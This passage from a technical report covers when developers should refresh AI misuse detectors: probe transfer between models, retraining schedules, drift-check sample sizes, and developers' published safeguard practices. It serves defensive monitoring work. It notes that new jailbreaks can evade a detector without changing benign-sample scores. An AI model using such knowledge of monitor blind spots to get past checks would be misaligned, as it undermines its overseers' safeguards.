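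Probes that predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct failed more clearly. When transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, they reached an AUC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the model's activations did contain the relevant information. Probes for trivia questions transferred well to the same model, with an AUC of 0.944. A developer couldn't have predicted from one task whether probes would transfer on the other, and would have needed labelled examples from the new model to find out.

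Anchored probes also degraded less when the model was fine-tuned. In the XSTest experiment, where ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098, anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3-billion one. The smaller losses may be due as much to combining layers as to the anchors, because the anchored probe used six layers together, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over the six layers taken separately. Anchored probes restricted to one layer lost up to 0.130 on the larger model, more than ordinary probes did.

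Bakker and Louizos measured AUC and the share of positive cases caught at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 1% in Shire and Kim's main tests. Changing models reduced the second measure more than it reduced AUC. Neither measure shows whether a threshold set on A would give the intended false-positive rate on B, so a developer that moves an anchored probe to a new model would still have to reset the threshold using benign prompts.

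## Choosing when to refresh and what to keep

New labels, new attacks and retraining all cost money, so the developer has to decide when to pay for them. It could refresh its data on fixed dates, at every release, or whenever a check detects a change.

Refreshing on a fixed schedule needs no monitoring or tuning, and it handles changes too slow to show up in any single week's figures. But the dates aren't tied to events, so the developer may pay for a refresh in a quiet quarter and then release a new model the following week. Fixed dates can also lead to rushed work. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its capability evaluations from three months to six, according to the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The latest round had finished three days late, and Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

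With a drift check, the developer refreshes the data only when there is evidence of a change. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that retraining malware classifiers only after detecting a change gave about the same accuracy as retraining them at every interval. The result depends on the check. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), at least one check on each of three datasets saved training energy without lowering the AUC. But another check found no drift in one dataset, so the model did no better than one that was never retrained. Two others detected drift so often on a different dataset that they used more energy than retraining on a fixed schedule.

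Regenerating data at every release suits a sudden change of model, because the developer knows the date in advance and can sample model B's replies before any user sees them. Refreshing on a calendar would leave B's detectors stale until the next scheduled date, and a check on live traffic can't detect the change until B is in use. Gradual drift in what users and attackers send has no known date, so a calendar or a live-traffic check suits it better. A developer that refreshed only at releases would not respond to new jailbreaks until the next release. It would also run a full refresh when the release was only a quantised copy, even though quantisation barely affected the AUC of Duan's probes.

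### Calendars compared with alarms

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared a calendar with two kinds of alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm triggered retraining when the recent error rate passed a fixed level. The other, called ADWIN, used a statistical test to compare older errors with newer ones. Each rule could retrain a simple classifier 5, 10 or 20 times. These are the accuracies after the drift began, on artificial data and with the classifier frozen between retrainings:

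| | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly worked better than retraining when an alarm went off, except under recurring drift, where the alarms did slightly better, possibly by chance. The error-rate alarm used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. Under gradual drift, the statistical alarm used only 30% of its allowed retrainings, because errors never rose sharply enough to trigger it.

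These results somewhat understate the value of alarms, because the main score didn't reward leaving retrainings unused, and saving money is the main reason to use one. The results also aren't evidence against refreshing at releases, since none of the rules had advance notice of the abrupt change. The simulation supplied the correct label right after every prediction, which no developer of a misuse detector can expect. When the classifier learned from each label as it arrived, no retraining rule did meaningfully better than never retraining. The nearest equivalent for a misuse detector is weekly self-training, whose labels are less reliable.

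Delays also limit how often retraining can happen. In one of the slower settings, a retraining took 520 steps to come into use, but the most frequent schedule had one due every 500 steps. The system could run only one at a time, so it skipped every second one. Similarly, a developer that needs six weeks to collect labels and retrain can't keep to a monthly schedule unless the rounds overlap.

### The cheapest interval under steady drift

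Suppose a refresh brings the detector up to date, and the monthly loss from missed attacks then grows by g every month. After t months the developer is losing gt a month, and over an interval of τ months the losses add up to gτ²/2. If each refresh costs C, the average monthly cost is

C/τ + gτ/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative, −C/τ² + g/2, is zero when

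τ = √(2C/g).

Take an invented detector that faces 100,000 attacks a month. Its miss rate rises by 0.59 percentage points a month, which is the average rise for Piet and colleagues' unchanged jailbreak detector. Each month therefore brings 590 more misses than the month before. If a miss costs $10, g is $5,900, and if a refresh costs $20,000, the best interval is

τ = √(2 × 20,000 / 5,900) ≈ 2.6 months.

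| Interval | Refreshes, per month | Extra misses, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20,000 | $2,950 | $22,950 |
| 2.6 months | $7,700 | $7,700 | $15,400 |
| 6 months | $3,300 | $17,700 | $21,000 |
| 12 months | $1,700 | $35,400 | $37,100 |

Refreshing every two or three months would cost less than 4% more than the minimum, so the exact interval isn't critical. The best interval depends heavily on the price of a miss, which is much harder to estimate than the other figures. At $1,000 per miss, the best interval is about eight days. The formula also assumes steady growth, which would not hold if one new jailbreak spread to thousands of users in a week.

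Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that drift detectors take no account of what retraining costs, and so call for it far too often when it is expensive. They prove that over T periods the cheapest plan retrains at most

T − √(α/L)

times. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and L is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate. In the example, α is 0.02 and L is 0.0059, so the limit is ten refreshes a year, about twice as many as the formula recommends. The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether, which it does whenever it falls below one.

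### When a release causes a jump

By the end of each 2.6-month interval in the example, the miss rate has risen by 1.5 points and the developer is losing $15,400 a month. If sudden jumps are rare, the developer should refresh whenever its losses reach that level, whatever the cause.

Suppose B's release raises the miss rate by five points overnight, which adds $50,000 a month. If the release comes halfway between two scheduled refreshes, waiting for the next one costs an extra $65,000, so the developer should refresh at once and restart the schedule from that date. A jump of half a point has the same effect as about 26 days of ordinary drift, so the developer should instead bring the next refresh forward by about 26 days.

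Before a release, the developer doesn't know how big the jump will be. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of failing to retrain after a shift.

If refreshing costs $20,000 and missing a five-point jump would cost $65,000, the developer should refresh when it thinks the jump is more than 31% likely. Katz recommends assuming a higher chance of a shift around product launches and requiring stronger evidence of one in quiet periods. Katz supports this proposal with reasoning and invented examples, not an experiment.

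A developer could get a rough starting estimate from published results. In ten of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons (56%), an update at least doubled a probe's false-positive rate. That is well above 31%, but most of those failures needed only a new threshold, which costs far less than $20,000. So it makes sense to run a check at every release and use the result to decide how much to regenerate.

### How large a drift check must be

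Suppose a detector should flag 1% of benign prompts. In a random sample of 2,000, the developer expects 20 flags, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4.

If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of flags rises from 20 to 40, an increase of about 4.5 standard deviations. An alarm set at 30 flags would go off in about 2% of checks when the rate hasn't changed and fail to go off in about 4% of checks when it has doubled.

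A sample of 200 prompts is too small to reliably detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. The expected number of flags would rise only from two to four, and an unchanged detector would produce four or more about one time in seven. It would take about 50,000 prompts to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% as reliably as the doubling, because a change one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the alarm is set at 30 flags, a developer that draws a new sample every week should expect about one false alarm a year, and one that draws a sample daily should expect about eight. After an alarm, repeating the check on another sample is much cheaper than an unnecessary refresh. When a model is updated, the developer can run the same stored prompts through the old and new models. This comparison is more sensitive because most differences between prompts cancel out.

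The alarm should also respond to unusually low counts. In the Mistral update that halved a probe's detections, 20 flags would have fallen to about one, and a developer who watched only for increases would have missed the drop.

More seriously, this check uses no harmful prompts, so a new jailbreak can get past the detector without changing any score in the sample. Checking for any change in the data doesn't solve this, since Shire and Kim found that such a check raised an alarm on about half of the harmless updates.

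To measure misses, the developer needs newly labelled attacks. If it gets 500 a month and the hypothetical detector starts at Piet and colleagues' initial miss rate of 0.2%, the detector would miss about one at first, four after a month and seven after two. The developer would usually see this drift within two months. The attacks are hard to find, because the detector doesn't flag the ones it misses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two ways of finding them. More powerful classifiers, too slow to run during a conversation, search for jailbreaks afterwards, and a bounty programme pays outsiders up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works on most questions in a dangerous field.

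### What developers say they do

Anthropic's report on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines all three rules. The company promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year and to review them before releasing a model that differs significantly from existing ones. It also promised to investigate and act within 30 days if it learns of a change that could undermine its safety argument.

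These commitments concern reassessment, and the report sets no interval for retraining the classifiers. According to the report, Anthropic can create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but putting it into service sometimes takes several days. In a test, the company split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on model-written variations of the earlier ones. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

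Fast, automated retraining shortens the best interval between refreshes. If a refresh cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the invented developer would do best to refresh about every 25 days. But C should also include the harm to legitimate users whom the new classifier blocks by mistake.

Other statements from Anthropic are less specific. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it says it updated its testing so that multi-turn evaluations would keep up with new kinds of attack.

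OpenAI has replaced a test set because scores had become too high. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests, and that it planned to stop publishing those results and use a harder set based on production data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still used such a set. It compared the new models with the latest versions of earlier ones, because an older model may have changed since its card came out.

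The same document shows why a developer should investigate a failed check before acting on it. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model online. The simulation may be unrepresentative, or the online trial may have missed something. OpenAI said it would look into the difference.

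### What to keep, and what to record with it

When a refresh is due, the developer doesn't have to replace everything:

| Stored item | When B replaces A | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | Keep, and add tasks that only B can do | Date and product |
| Prompts | Keep, but run them again on B | Source, date, any publication, and which model's failures led to its selection |
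| Responses | Keep as labelled examples, and collect B's own | Exact checkpoint, system prompt, sampling settings, tokens and their probabilities |
| Labels | Keep if the rules are the same, and recheck a sample | Person or model that judged, version of the rules, date |
| Tool results | Keep with their session, and rerun or simulate if B acts differently | Tool version and state of the files or accounts |
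| Activations | Compute again | Checkpoint, layer, precision and tokens read |
| Thresholds | Set again and test | Target false-positive rate and the prompts used |

Some of these records can't be recovered later. To reweight A's responses, the developer needs the probability that A gave each token, which it can't compute after deleting A's weights. It also needs to save the tokens themselves, not only the text. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), splitting text into tokens again can turn one agent session into several training examples, which may give that session too much weight.

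Whether a label lasts depends on what it describes. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning clothes-folding robot system that makes two kinds of prediction. The robot's chance of success depends on the current policy, so the system records that prediction during the attempt and never recalculates it. Its estimate of how much folding is complete depends mainly on the state of the garment, so it stays valid for old attempts. For a chat assistant, "this reply contains instructions for a weapon" is like the folding estimate, and "this user will probably ask again" is like the chance of success. The folding system also reduces the share of training drawn from each set of old attempts by 2% per training round, which halves it after about 34 rounds, but keeps the share of human demonstrations fixed.

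Old responses can also remain useful as examples to imitate. *ROSS* (2026) took successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and trained two checkpoints on them, one from before the run and one from after. Both reached similar scores, so the stored attempts contained skills that a different checkpoint could learn. But the checkpoints came from the same line of training, so this doesn't show that a new release would benefit as much.

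### Reuse, correct or re-collect

Agent sessions are especially expensive to replace because every new attempt needs tool calls. *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (Yang and Huang, 2026) offers a way to decide which old sessions are still good enough. In its example, a refund agent can begin by checking either the order's status or the customer's eligibility. The developer has many old sessions starting each way and knows which first check led to more successes. After an update, the agent behaves differently later in the session, so the other first check may now work better.

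The method first estimates how much the update has changed the gap between the two success rates. For each later action in an old session, it computes

z = p_new / p_old − 1,

where the probabilities are those that the new and old agents give to the action. It multiplies each z by how much better or worse the session turned out than expected, and adds up the results. Adding avoids the huge weights that come from multiplying ratios along a session, but it is accurate only for small updates.

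Let ĉ be the old gap, δ the estimated change, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the margins of error for the old gap, the change and the corrected gap. The method then has three options:

1. Reuse the old result if |ĉ| − r₁ > |δ| + r₂.
2. Otherwise, use the corrected gap if |ĉ + δ| > r₃.
3. Otherwise, run the new agent and collect fresh sessions.

Suppose that checking the order first succeeded 10 percentage points more often in the old data, with a margin of error of 3, so the gap could be as small as 7 points. If the estimated change in the gap is −2 points with a margin of 2, the gap could have shrunk by 4 points, which is less than 7, so the old ranking stands. If the change is −5 points with a margin of 3, the gap could have shrunk by 8 points, which is more than 7, so the first test fails. The corrected gap is then 5 points. The old ranking still holds if the margin on that gap is 4, but new sessions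 are needed if it is 6.

On simulated tasks that the researchers had not used for development, the method needed an average of 286 new tool steps, compared with 472 for a simpler rule based on the old gap. The chosen actions were almost equally good, falling short of the best possible success rate by 0.673 percentage points for the method and 0.669 for the rule. Always reusing old results needed no new steps but nearly doubled the shortfall, to 1.284 points.

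How often the method collected new sessions depended on where the agent had changed:

| | Reused | Corrected | Collected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 55.4% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| Updates aimed at steps that follow only some of the starts | 31.8% | 12.3% | 55.9% |

An update that improves the agent at a step shared by both starts may not change their ranking, while a smaller update that affects only one of them can reverse it. The overall distance between two models is therefore a poor guide to whether a comparison has gone stale. Yang and Huang also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for a simulated shop. Changes in the gaps between starts correlated at 0.58 with their measure of where the agent had changed, but at only 0.21 with the overall KL divergence. In this experiment, the method reduced the number of new tool steps from 207 to 143.

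The savings don't account for collecting the old sessions or calibrating the margins. The fine-tune was also modest, raising the success rate from 36.8% to 44.2%. In the simulations, the correction did worse than no correction after the largest updates. For a new release like B, the developer should expect to collect far more of its sessions again.
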